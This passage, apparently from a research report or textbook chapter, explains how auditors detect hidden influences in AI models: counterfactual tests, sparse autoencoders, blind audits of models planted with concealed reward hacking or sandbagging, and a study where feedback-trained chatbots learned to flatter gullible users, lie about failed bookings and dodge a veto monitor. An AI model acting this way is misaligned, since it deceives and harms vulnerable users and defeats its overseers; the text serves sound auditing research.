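An effect of 3.7 points means 37 more approvals per 1,000 applications. With an effect this small, a single pair of applications is weak evidence. The researchers ran the models with some randomness and collected one response to each version, so some decisions would have flipped even between two identical applications. The evidence for an influence is that decisions flipped more often in one direction than in the other.

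Random flips also make the citation rate hard to interpret. Suppose 200 decisions flip, 120 towards the minority applicant and 80 away. Up to 160 of these flips could be chance, leaving 40 that religion caused. If the model cites religion in 25 of the 200 cases, the citation rate is 12.5%. But if all 25 are among those 40, the model cited religion in 63% of the decisions that depended on it.

Arcuschin and colleagues report that only 35 of the 52 effects have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. This seems to conflict with the corrected test, which all 52 passed. The likely reason is that they calculated the intervals with a formula for two unrelated samples, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide.

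A more serious problem is that a rewrite can change more than the intended concept. In the published example of formal writing, the casual applicant wants a loan to "take a nice vacation", while the formal applicant wants one so that "my family and me" can recharge. Only the formal version mentions a family, which might also matter to a lender. Other edits produce unlikely applicants, such as a Hindu named Miguel Garcia.

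The result for Spanish is similarly hard to interpret, because any extra skill may improve a CV. In three repeats with newly generated rewrites for Gemma 3 12B, adding Spanish raised the acceptance rate by 0.7 to 2.6 points, and adding skill at operating equipment raised it by 1.9 to 2.8. The researchers also compared languages in four models, using 200 pairs for each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while the effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to 2.0. Arcuschin and colleagues take this as a sign that ethnic or cultural associations contribute to the effect. However, none of the language effects remained significant after the correction, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, in which the search had found the effect.

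The search also can't find a concept that the proposing model doesn't propose. To test the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to decide loans by a secret criterion and to hide it, and the search found the criterion in 34 of 40 trials. This is limited evidence for the method because the criteria came from the search's own list of concepts, so the trials did not test whether the model would have proposed them. The researchers also instructed Gemma to "always" approve or reject on the criterion, which produces much larger effects than those the search found in unaltered models.

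Repeating a search helps somewhat, because the proposals vary. In five searches on the same model and task, a gender effect appeared in all five, effects of English proficiency and formal tone in four each, and an effect of minority ethnicity in two. The auditor can also add concepts by hand, and people who know the business may suggest ones that a language model would not.

### Why stated reasons cannot settle the matter

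The fifth step of the search drops concepts that the model cites, because Arcuschin and colleagues wanted influences that someone reading the model's reasoning would miss. An auditor with a broader purpose should keep those concepts. When the researchers tested English proficiency, a concept from the loan task, in the hiring task, it changed the acceptance rate by 21.5 percentage points, more than any of the 52 reported effects. This step removed it because the model cited it in 79% of its responses.

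Whether a model mentions a variable also doesn't establish whether it used it. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up applicants' demographics far more often than the other models. It mentioned one concept related to race in 67.5% of its responses to the original cases, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It sometimes called the information irrelevant to the decision, but an auditor can only verify that with a test that changes the information. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems, partly by reading their reasoning, are weakening.

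### Sparse autoencoders

An auditor can also extract candidate concepts from a network's activations, without anyone having to propose them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) describes as an unsupervised method, meaning that it needs no labels. It has two parts. An encoder turns the activations h into a list of features z, nearly all of which are zero for any one case. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from those few features:

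$$z = \mathrm{encoder}(h), \qquad \hat h = Wz + b$$

Training makes the rebuilt activations ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping most of z at zero. Because each case can use only a few features, a feature tends to correspond to something that recurs across cases, such as a topic or a tone. To interpret a feature, a person or a language model reads the cases where its value is highest. Each feature has a direction in the activations (a column of W). The auditor can edit the activations along this direction, as with a probe, to test whether the feature affects decisions.

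The same tool can search the data a model learns from. Developers train chat models partly on preference data, in which people read two responses and choose the better one. The label shows which response they preferred but not why, so their tastes can become omitted variables. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for these tastes in seven such datasets. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. The autoencoder had 32 features, about four of which were active for any given pair.

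A language model read five pairs where a feature was strong and wrote a description of that feature. A second model applied each description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept only the features whose descriptions passed a significance test with a Bonferroni correction. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

On LMArena, a site where the public compares chatbots, refusing the user's request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points. In a dataset called Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered it by 34 points. A developer who knew only which responses people preferred might not have expected either result. The first affects safety, because users often voted for toxic content over a refusal. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, safety on a standard benchmark improved by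 37% with no loss of general performance.

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that these features are only correlated with the votes. People who voted against responses about sustainability may have disliked something else about them. The features also missed part of what drives the votes, since predictions based on them improved on guessing by only 67% as much as a fine-tuned language model's did. The autoencoder receives only the differences between the two responses, so it can't detect a variable that never differs between them.

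### Subgroups where errors concentrate

With an ordinary predictive model, the auditor can search for groups of people whose outcomes the model predicts unusually badly. One way is to calculate each person's error, such as claims minus price, and train a small decision tree to predict that error from the other data on file. The tree divides people into subgroups using a few yes-or-no questions, and any subgroup with a large average error is worth investigating.

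The search has to include facts that the model did not use. In the postcode example, prices match average claims in both areas, so searching by postcode finds nothing. But suppose the insurer's files also record the language each customer chose for letters, and that 30% of group B and nobody in group A chose a second language. If language makes no difference to claims within group B, the southern customers who chose the second language cost the insurer 600 on average and pay 440. The tree can find this shortfall of 160 even though nobody recorded group and these customers are only 6% of those in the south. The auditor then has to work out what else these customers have in common, since the language of their letters did not cause their claims.

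The number of possible subgroups grows quickly with the number of facts recorded about each person. Twenty yes-or-no facts define 9,920 subgroups of people who share one, two or three answers, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.000005. It is usually better to search one half of the records and test only the few worst subgroups on the other half. With five such tests, each p-value only has to be below 0.01.

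A subgroup can also have a high error rate because its cases are hard to predict. A faulty outcome measure can hide a problem entirely. The hospital algorithm predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients, so a search for large errors in predicted spending could have missed the racial gap in health.

### Blind audits of models with planted objectives

Search methods are hard to judge on real systems because nobody knows what there is to find. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one such exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025). Marks's team trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams of human auditors found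 the objective.

The result of an audit can depend on the auditors' access to the model. Sheshadri and colleagues contrast that exercise with one by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which models deliberately underperformed on tests. Submitting prompts and reading the answers was not enough to identify the underperforming models.

People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues instead used a language model with tools as an automated auditor. They built 56 target models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways, and trained every model not to confess. After each investigation the auditor made 10 guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous because an auditor of a real system would have to follow up all 10.

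The automated auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the target model then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. When the auditor had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often didn't use the tool.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average, but they helped with one of the target models that were biased against AI regulation. The auditor found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it also had features from a sparse autoencoder. Several features concerned AI governance, which led the auditor to ask about it. Two tools that needed only prompts reached 15 of 16 on the same model. In another case, the features pointed to the format of programming contests, but the auditor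 failed to guess that the target wrote test answers directly into its code.

The planted behaviour most like a hidden variable depended on the user's employer. The target gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this by chatting with the target. A more successful tool had the target write the user's messages. Many of the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic, so the auditor did not need to suspect beforehand that the employer mattered. The auditor then compared how the target treated users from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

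The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest type of target and 22.2% for the hardest. Influences that a model picks up during ordinary training may be even harder to find, because the narrow training used to plant a behaviour can leave unusually clear traces. However, the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and newer models may use the same tools better.

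A failed search is informative about the search method only if the model has the behaviour being sought. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) therefore screened 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Only seven passed. The paper's search method worked on all seven, but if the benchmark had included the other six, its results would have partly reflected how weak the planted behaviours were.

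### How the set-up changes an automated audit

Automated auditors' results also depend on the information they start with. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied Petri, a widely used tool in which one model invents situations to provoke a behaviour in the target and other models score the result from 1 to 10. They tested four combinations of auditor and target on coding tasks, usually with 20 audits per condition.

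Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration, which earlier researchers had done to make the situations more realistic, reduced the average score for reward hacking from 4.8 to 1.3 in one combination and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. Giving it transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related test raised the score in all four combinations, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase also appeared without transcripts to reveal the target's weaknesses, when Slater and colleagues supplied only the abstract of the paper describing that test. The abstract probably helped by giving the auditor a clearer idea of what to provoke. Neither the codebase nor the transcripts consistently affected the other two behaviours in the study.

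The target model stayed the same within each comparison, so a score of 1.3 or 1.7 reflected the auditor's instructions as well as the target's tendencies. An auditor who gets a low score should vary the instructions and the auditing model before treating the score as evidence that the behaviour is absent.

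## How reinforcement learning agents infer what they are not told

A reinforcement learning agent gathers information step by step, unlike an insurer's pricing model, which receives all its data about a customer at once. Over a conversation or a game, the agent can therefore infer things that no single observation reveals, such as whether the person it is talking to is gullible.

### Partial observability and the belief state

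An environment is partially observable if the agent's observations do not reveal the environment's full state. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) sets out the usual formal model. The environment has a state s, which the agent never receives. After an action a, the state changes to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′). The agent has to base its next action on its history, which is all its observations and actions so far.

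The belief state b gives the probability of each possible state in light of that history. After each step, an ideal agent would update it as follows:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum predicts the new state from the old belief and the action. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to states that make the latest observation likely, and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the hidden variable never changes, as with a person's character during one conversation, the update is just Bayes' rule, which BISG applies to surnames.

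An action's expected immediate reward is an average over the possible states, weighted by the belief:

$$E[r \mid \text{history}, a] = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s, a)$$

This is the averaging formula from insurance pricing, with the history in place of the inputs. Future beliefs also depend on the past only through the current belief, so the best policy needs nothing else from the history. When a hidden variable changes which action earns the most reward, a policy that responds to evidence about that variable can usually earn more than one that does not. Training on reward therefore favours inferring the variable, whether or not anyone wants the agent to do so.

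### An illustrative chatbot

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are gullible (all numbers here are invented). The phrase "just tell me what to think" appears in 60% of messages from gullible users and 3% of messages from everyone else, making it 20 times as likely to come up in a gullible user's message. Flattery earns the chatbot a reward of +1 from a gullible user and −1 from anyone else, and a plain answer earns 0.

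Before any cue, the odds that a user is gullible are 0.02 to 0.98. One cue multiplies the odds by 20, raising the probability to 29%. If cues are independent among users of the same type, a second cue multiplies the odds by 20 again, raising the probability to 89%. At probability p, the average reward for flattery is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 50%.

| Cues so far | Probability that the user is gullible | Expected reward from flattery |
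|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | −0.96 |
| 1 | 29% | −0.42 |
| 2 | 89% | +0.78 |

The best policy answers plainly after the first cue and flatters after the second. Nobody supplied "gullible" as an input, and the policy need not contain anything like that concept, because a policy that only counted the phrases would behave the same way.

If 100,000 users each sent two messages, 720 of the 2,000 gullible users would give both cues, as would 88 of the other 98,000. The chatbot would flatter these 808 people, less than 1% of users. An auditor who read 100 conversations chosen at random would have a 44% chance of finding no flattery.

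The agent can also act to improve its estimate. After one cue, the chatbot could ask a harmless question whose answer might contain the second cue. That cue would appear about 20% of the time, and flattery would then have an average reward of 0.78, so the question is worth asking if it reduces the reward by less than about 0.15. One such question would not help with a user who has given no cue, because a single cue would not change what the chatbot does next. Under the best policy, the chatbot may therefore question only some users, purely for the information, and the question itself would not look suspicious.

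### How training on reward fills an agent's memory

A language model can reread the whole conversation each time it answers, so it can work out its estimate afresh from the text. A recurrent network instead has a memory of fixed size, a list of numbers h that it updates at every step:

$$h_t = u(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The belief update also combines an old summary with the latest action and observation. Training does not specify what the memory should store. When the network mispredicts future reward, the training algorithm traces the error back through the earlier updates and adjusts the weights that determined what the memory kept. As a result, the memory tends to keep evidence that helps predict reward many steps later.

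Lambrechts and colleagues trained five kinds of recurrent network in a T-shaped maze and estimated how many bits of information each network's memory carried about the ideal belief. The agent's first observation reveals whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, and the agent has to remember it for the corridor's full length of 50 or 100 steps. The amount of information rose during training along with the reward. In the 50-step maze, no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward, and the best reached about 6.5 of a possible 6.7 bits.

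These totals are a poor measure of whether the network retained the treasure's location, though, because that location accounts for only one bit. The rest concerns the agent's position in the corridor, so a network could have stored over 5 bits and still lost the one needed to choose the correct turn.

An agent's memory can also carry over from one attempt at a task to the next. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained agents on mazes and video games where the hidden task stayed the same over several attempts, resetting the environment but not the agent's memory after each one. The agents typically began solving unfamiliar tasks within a few attempts, without any change to their weights. Their memories settled into stable loops, and different behaviours corresponded to differently shaped loops. An auditor who cleared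 the memory before every test would miss any behaviour that appears only after the agent has identified the task.

### Whether memory holds the whole belief

Researchers disagree about how much of the belief state a trained memory should contain. The standard view is that the memory should approximate the full belief, because the full belief is sufficient for acting well. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that the memory needs only the part that affects the action. In their theory, that part is the gradient of the value function, which is how much the expected future cost would change if the state changed slightly. They call the two views "nested rather than opposed", because an agent has to derive the gradient from some estimate of the state.

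To follow the best policy, the chatbot has to distinguish between seeing no cues, one cue and two cues, but it never has to represent 29%. If it could not ask questions, it would only need to store whether it had seen two cues. An auditor whose probe failed to recover the exact probability might conclude that the chatbot had no estimate of gullibility, even though it reliably flattered gullible users.

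Leeftink and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated nonlinear system that an agent had to stabilise from partial voltage readings. A linear model given the true state explained 87% of the variance in the gradient, so a network's memory had to explain more than that to show that it encoded the gradient and not merely the state. Of six kinds of network trained on reward alone, only one clearly exceeded 87%. Five of the six exceeded it when the researchers added a training objective that rewarded encoding the gradient. The theory therefore describes what would be useful for a memory to encode better than it describes what networks usually learn from reward alone.

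There is better evidence that training discards variables that do not matter at all. Lambrechts and colleagues added randomly drifting quantities to the environment. The agent could partly observe them, but they had no effect on reward. The information about them in the agent's memory fell during training and kept falling after the policy had become optimal, but it did not disappear. With four such quantities, the memory still carried more information about them than about the relevant part of the state, because there was more to know about them.

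An agent's memory may also store what the evidence suggests without storing how reliable that evidence is. Xiao (2026), in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, tested this with a task in which agents had to guess a hidden label from noisy readings without being told how noisy they were. An agent with an explicit measure of uncertainty earned an average reward of 0.919, while one with only a summary of the evidence earned 0.924. When the noise was worse than in training, the agent with the uncertainty measure did slightly better, earning 0.650 to the other's 0.643. These differences are small and each agent was trained only three times, so the experiment does not settle whether agents need a separate measure of uncertainty.

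### When reward does not teach the hidden state

An agent trained on reward can also fail to learn to track a hidden state that its memory could easily hold. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, studied tasks in which the agent only has to keep track of the symbols it has observed, because the state follows exactly from them. In one task, a string of 0s and 1s appears one symbol at a time. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, the rest are random, and the agent earns a reward if the number of 1s ends up even. An agent that keeps count can win 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random play, because it can correct the total whenever it chooses the last symbol.

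A recurrent network tracked the count perfectly when Allchin trained it on the correct answers. When Allchin trained it on reward with a simple algorithm, it did no better than random play, and a probe found almost no trace of the count in its memory. Five times as much training did not help. With a stronger algorithm, the network won about 60% of the time and partially encoded the count. The task is hard to learn gradually because remembering all but one of the symbols does not help the network win. By contrast, an agent can benefit from recognising only some of the cues that a user is gullible.

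Allchin proposes a warning sign that an auditor can check before training: no symbol in the task ever moves two different states to the same next state. In such tasks, no observation resets the state, so the agent has to track it from the beginning. Agents failed to learn the state in 86 of 103 new tasks of this kind. Most of the agents that failed also earned little reward, and few earned high reward. In one harder counting task, an extra signal that revealed the state on a tenth of the steps raised the probe's accuracy from 14 to 38 percentage points above that of a constant guess. An agent is thus more likely to infer a hidden variable if observations occasionally reveal it.

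### What a capable agent must know about its environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of how its environment works. This world model approximates the transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which every state is reachable from every other and the rules never change. The agent observes the state fully, takes goals as instructions and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal can consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

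The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 35% of the time. An auditor has the robot choose a goal for 20 pushes, going left first to aim for at most k openings or right first to aim for more than k. An ideal robot chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. At k = 6 it goes right, because the probability of more than six openings is 58%, and at k = 7 it goes left. The switch puts the expected number of openings at about 7 in 20, so the auditor can estimate the probability at about 35% without inspecting the robot's memory.

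For an agent that is less than perfect, the error in each recovered probability P is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this error bound is 0.07 for the door. For an event that happens 2% of the time, it is about 0.02, as large as the probability, so the agent may have learned nothing about the event. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in an artificial environment with 20 states. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average.

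The theorem has two limits that matter for hidden variables. It does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, and Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. They also point out that the theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) partly removes another obstacle, the assumption of full observation. The extended theorem covers agents that act randomly or cannot observe the state, provided that δ is below one half. But its goals still refer to the true states, and an agent can achieve such a goal without knowing that it has. The theorem would fail if the goals referred to observations instead. For example, if every state looked the same, an agent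 could achieve all of these goals while knowing nothing about the world.

Even the extended theorem concerns how the environment behaves in general, not which state it is in now. A chatbot could know exactly how gullible people respond to flattery without knowing whether the current user is gullible. The theorem also requires competence on every goal in a large family, a standard most chatbots have not met. An auditor therefore needs experimental evidence to show that a language model infers such a trait and acts on it.

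### A language model that targeted gullible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes the most direct experiment. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, and trained it further to earn good ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, they collected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and trained the model to produce more answers like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. They repeated this until the ratings levelled off.

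They first made all users exploitable, meaning that harmful answers could win good ratings from them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in each of four settings:

- In therapy-style conversations, the chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or act violently.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it strongly agreed with whatever the user believed, however extreme.
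- When a booking failed because of a software error, it often told the user that the booking had succeeded.

In the booking task, the hidden variable was the error, which the user could not observe, and the chatbot learned during training to take advantage of this.

For the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users exploitable. Another model wrote a background for each user, which implied that exploitable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. The chatbot received this text but no label identifying the users whose ratings it could exploit. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the rest appropriately.

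This inference was fairly easy, because a background that implies gullibility is a much stronger cue than a stray phrase. However, the chatbot still targeted the exploitable users when the text did not describe them as gullible. Any recognisable difference between the two groups' texts could serve as a proxy, because training only needed to link that difference to the ratings. Each therapy conversation also consisted of a single answer, so the chatbot needed neither a long memory nor a plan.

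Standard evaluations did not detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one for toxic language. Even models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as the original model, and those trained with 2% exploitable users scored no differently from it. This is probably because the tests did not include the cues that triggered the behaviour. Including the cues in 2% of test prompts would not have helped much, since misconduct in 2% of cases can change an average rate by at most 2 percentage points.

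Two attempts to prevent the harm partly backfired. In the first, the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But they improved the scores on the standard evaluations, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the model safer than before.

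In the second, another language model vetoed harmful conversations before the chatbot could train on them. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the veto worked best in every task. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This was harder for the veto model to detect as harmful. Training still rewarded keeping the user from learning about the error, and the veto had removed only the most obvious way to do that.

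Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. In this reasoning, the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although the researchers had not trained it to reason this way. It sometimes mentioned the user's character, but an auditor who believed its explanations would have concluded that the model was adapting its help to each person.

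The main objection to the study is that all the users were simulated. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful answers, and they concede that the setting in which users were unsure about a harmful act was unrealistic. They did not test real people because repeated deployment would have been costly and possibly unethical. They reply that only a small minority of real users would have to give such feedback for the problem to arise. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human ratings led language models to mislead the raters on factual and coding questions.

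The reply is persuasive that exploitable users exist, but less persuasive that a model could tell them apart. The simulated users came in two types with backgrounds written to match, whereas real people give fainter cues and less consistent ratings. The experiment shows that ordinary training on feedback can produce unintended targeting, but not how often commercial chatbots do this. The model's size is a weaker objection, since the researchers also found that harmful behaviour increased in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger and newer models should also be better at picking up faint cues.

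### Learning a correlate of the goal

An agent's only evidence of its designers' goal is the reward. If something else always accompanied the goal during training, the agent cannot tell from the reward which of the two its designers wanted. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still jump and avoid obstacles, but it had learned to go right instead of to get the coin.

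Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out when this can happen. In their example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always heads for that corner earns within 1% of the maximum reward. Training rarely gets closer to the maximum than that, so it doesn't rule out this policy. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of later mazes, the mouse could fail in all of those. In general, the wrong goal can survive if training tolerates a shortfall from the maximum reward at least as large as the share of training cases that distinguish the wrong goal from the right one.

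Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing which cases the agent trains on. An adversary searches for mazes where the agent's regret, the gap between what it earns and what the best policy would earn, is greatest. A mouse that heads for the corner and ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary keeps choosing such mazes until the mouse learns to find the cheese. They prove that a policy which comes close to minimising the worst-case regret cannot lose much reward by pursuing the wrong goal in any of the available mazes. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than standard training but still failed sometimes. The method also needs a reward that is correct in unusual cases, where designers are most likely to have made mistakes.

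An agent's earlier learning can also persist after its goal changes. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned one target, and the other 96 learned a second target after the first. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. The choices were mostly consistent, and a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing.

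Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour, although the training reward gave no reason to prefer either. Agents trained on one target and then another still favoured features of the first, even when the second did not share them. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second target's other feature. Reversing the training order could therefore produce an agent with different preferences. These are small agents in a toy environment, but large language models also go through several stages of training, so an auditor who knows only the latest reward may miss an influence from an earlier stage.

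### Disagreements that the ratings do not record

Developers who train a chatbot on preference data usually first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to earn a high score from that model. The data seldom record what kind of person made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), call such missing information hidden context. It includes differences in raters' tastes and in the instructions they followed.

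Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a plain one and 40% prefer the plain one. The standard reward model then scores the flattering answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. Suppose also that flattery gives 1 point of benefit to each person who likes it and does 3 points of harm to each of the others. Its average effect is harmful, at 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points per person. The reward model cannot detect this because the data don't include who made each choice or how strongly they felt about it.

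Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that in this setting scores each answer by its average rate of winning against the alternatives. The ranking can therefore depend on answers that no rater ranks first. For example, suppose a refusal is added to the example above, and the 60% rank the answers flattering, plain, refusal, while the 40% rank them plain, refusal, flattering. If every pair appears equally often, the flattering answer wins 60% of its comparisons. The plain answer wins 40% against the flattering answer and 100% against the refusal, for an average of 70%, so it now comes first even though 60% of raters still prefer the flattering answer to it.

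The reward model does not always average raters' tastes uniformly across conversations. If people who ask about programming mostly dislike flattery and people who ask for personal advice mostly like it, the model can learn to penalise flattery in the first kind of conversation and reward it in the second. The conversation partly reveals the rater's taste, which is an omitted variable, so the chatbot can learn to treat the two groups differently even though no record identifies them.

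Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed for some unrecorded reason. In their experiments, this method detected hidden context in real preference data, and training with it made chatbots less vulnerable to prompts designed to bypass their safety training. An auditor can use it to detect an unrecorded difference between raters, but must still find out what the difference is.

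## Why a reinforcement learning policy is harder to audit

The tests for predictive models treat each decision as the result of one set of inputs. An auditor can collect those inputs, change one of them, and compare the output with what happened later. A policy's action can depend on everything the agent has observed so far, and the action affects what the agent observes next. This weakens all of those tests to varying degrees.

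### Evidence spread over a trajectory

If an auditor's classifier receives only single observations, the test of whether inputs reveal a hidden variable can badly understate what an agent could infer from a sequence of them. Suppose a chatbot has two types of user, and a certain phrase appears in 55% of messages from one type and 45% from the other. A classifier given one message has an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. If messages are independent given the user's type, counting the phrase over 25 messages from one user gives an AUC of 0.76, and over 100 messages 0.92.

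The auditor can train the classifier on whole histories instead, but the histories depend on the policy. An agent that asks probing questions gets more revealing answers, so a classifier trained on an old policy's conversations may underestimate what a new policy could infer. Histories also include the agent's own actions. If a chatbot already flatters gullible users, a classifier can recognise those users by the flattery, so its score no longer measures only what the users revealed. The auditor also has to run probes at many points in the conversation, because an agent's memory cannot encode a trait before any evidence of it arrives.

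Changing one cue at a time can miss an influence for the same reason. The best policy in the gullibility example flatters only after two cues, so inserting one cue changes the answer only if the conversation already contains another. About 7% of two-message conversations in that example do. An auditor who edited 1,000 real conversations would probably find the effect, but one who wrote a few test cases with no other cues would not. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly, since 20 candidate cues make 1,140 sets of three.

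An early change also affects the rest of the conversation. If the added cue makes the chatbot answer differently, the user will reply differently, and a few turns later the two conversations may have little in common. Replaying the user's recorded replies keeps the conversations similar, but those replies then respond to answers the chatbot never gave in the replayed conversation.

### No fixed dataset and no correct answers

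A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so its policy determines which outcomes it can learn from. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how misleading the resulting records can be. Equality of opportunity, a common standard of fairness, requires a lender to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group. Suppose a lender approves 90% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 50% in group B. Its records show who was creditworthy only among the people it approved, so the approval rate among applicants known to be creditworthy is 100% in both groups. The measured gap is therefore zero, whatever the true gap is.

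The lender can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but this introduces another error. If the auditor wants the difference in creditworthiness between the groups, the measured gap (A minus B) equals the true gap plus

$$r_A\,\varepsilon_A - r_B\,\varepsilon_B$$

where r is the share of a group that the lender rejects and ε is how much the predictions overstate repayment among those rejected. Suppose the lender rejects 20% of A and 50% of B, and the predictions are 10 percentage points too high for rejected people in both groups. This adds 2 points to A's measured rate and 5 to B's, which hides 3 points of any gap in A's favour. The predictions are equally inaccurate for both groups, but the lender relies on them more often for B.

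A policy trained to shrink the measured gap could therefore do so just by changing whom it rejects. Valdrighi and colleagues propose a training method that limits this error and encourages the policy to explore. In partly simulated tests, an agent trained this way came close to the fairness and performance of one that received the true outcomes.

Even complete records would not include a correct answer for each action. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) identifies this lack of labelled answers as a difficulty in evaluating explanations of agents. An auditor can compare an insurance price with the customer's later claims, but a chess move that loses a piece may win the game 30 moves later. An auditor cannot directly apply the coefficient-shift test on claims or the search for subgroups with large errors, because both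 need an outcome for each decision. Total reward is a poor replacement because an agent that earns less from one group of users may be treating them worse, or those users may be harder to please.

### Explanations that highlight parts of an observation

Researchers often explain an agent's behaviour with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an observation that most influence its action. One way to make such a map is to blur each small region of the screen in turn and measure how much the agent's output changes.

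Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 11 papers that relied on saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. Only three of the claims had further experimental support. They then tested some typical claims on two Atari video games by changing the state of the game instead of blurring pixels.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and agents often open a tunnel through it. The maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when the researchers moved the wall sideways, the highlighting did not move with the tunnel, as it should have if the agent were aiming at tunnels. Its strength varied with the tunnel's position.

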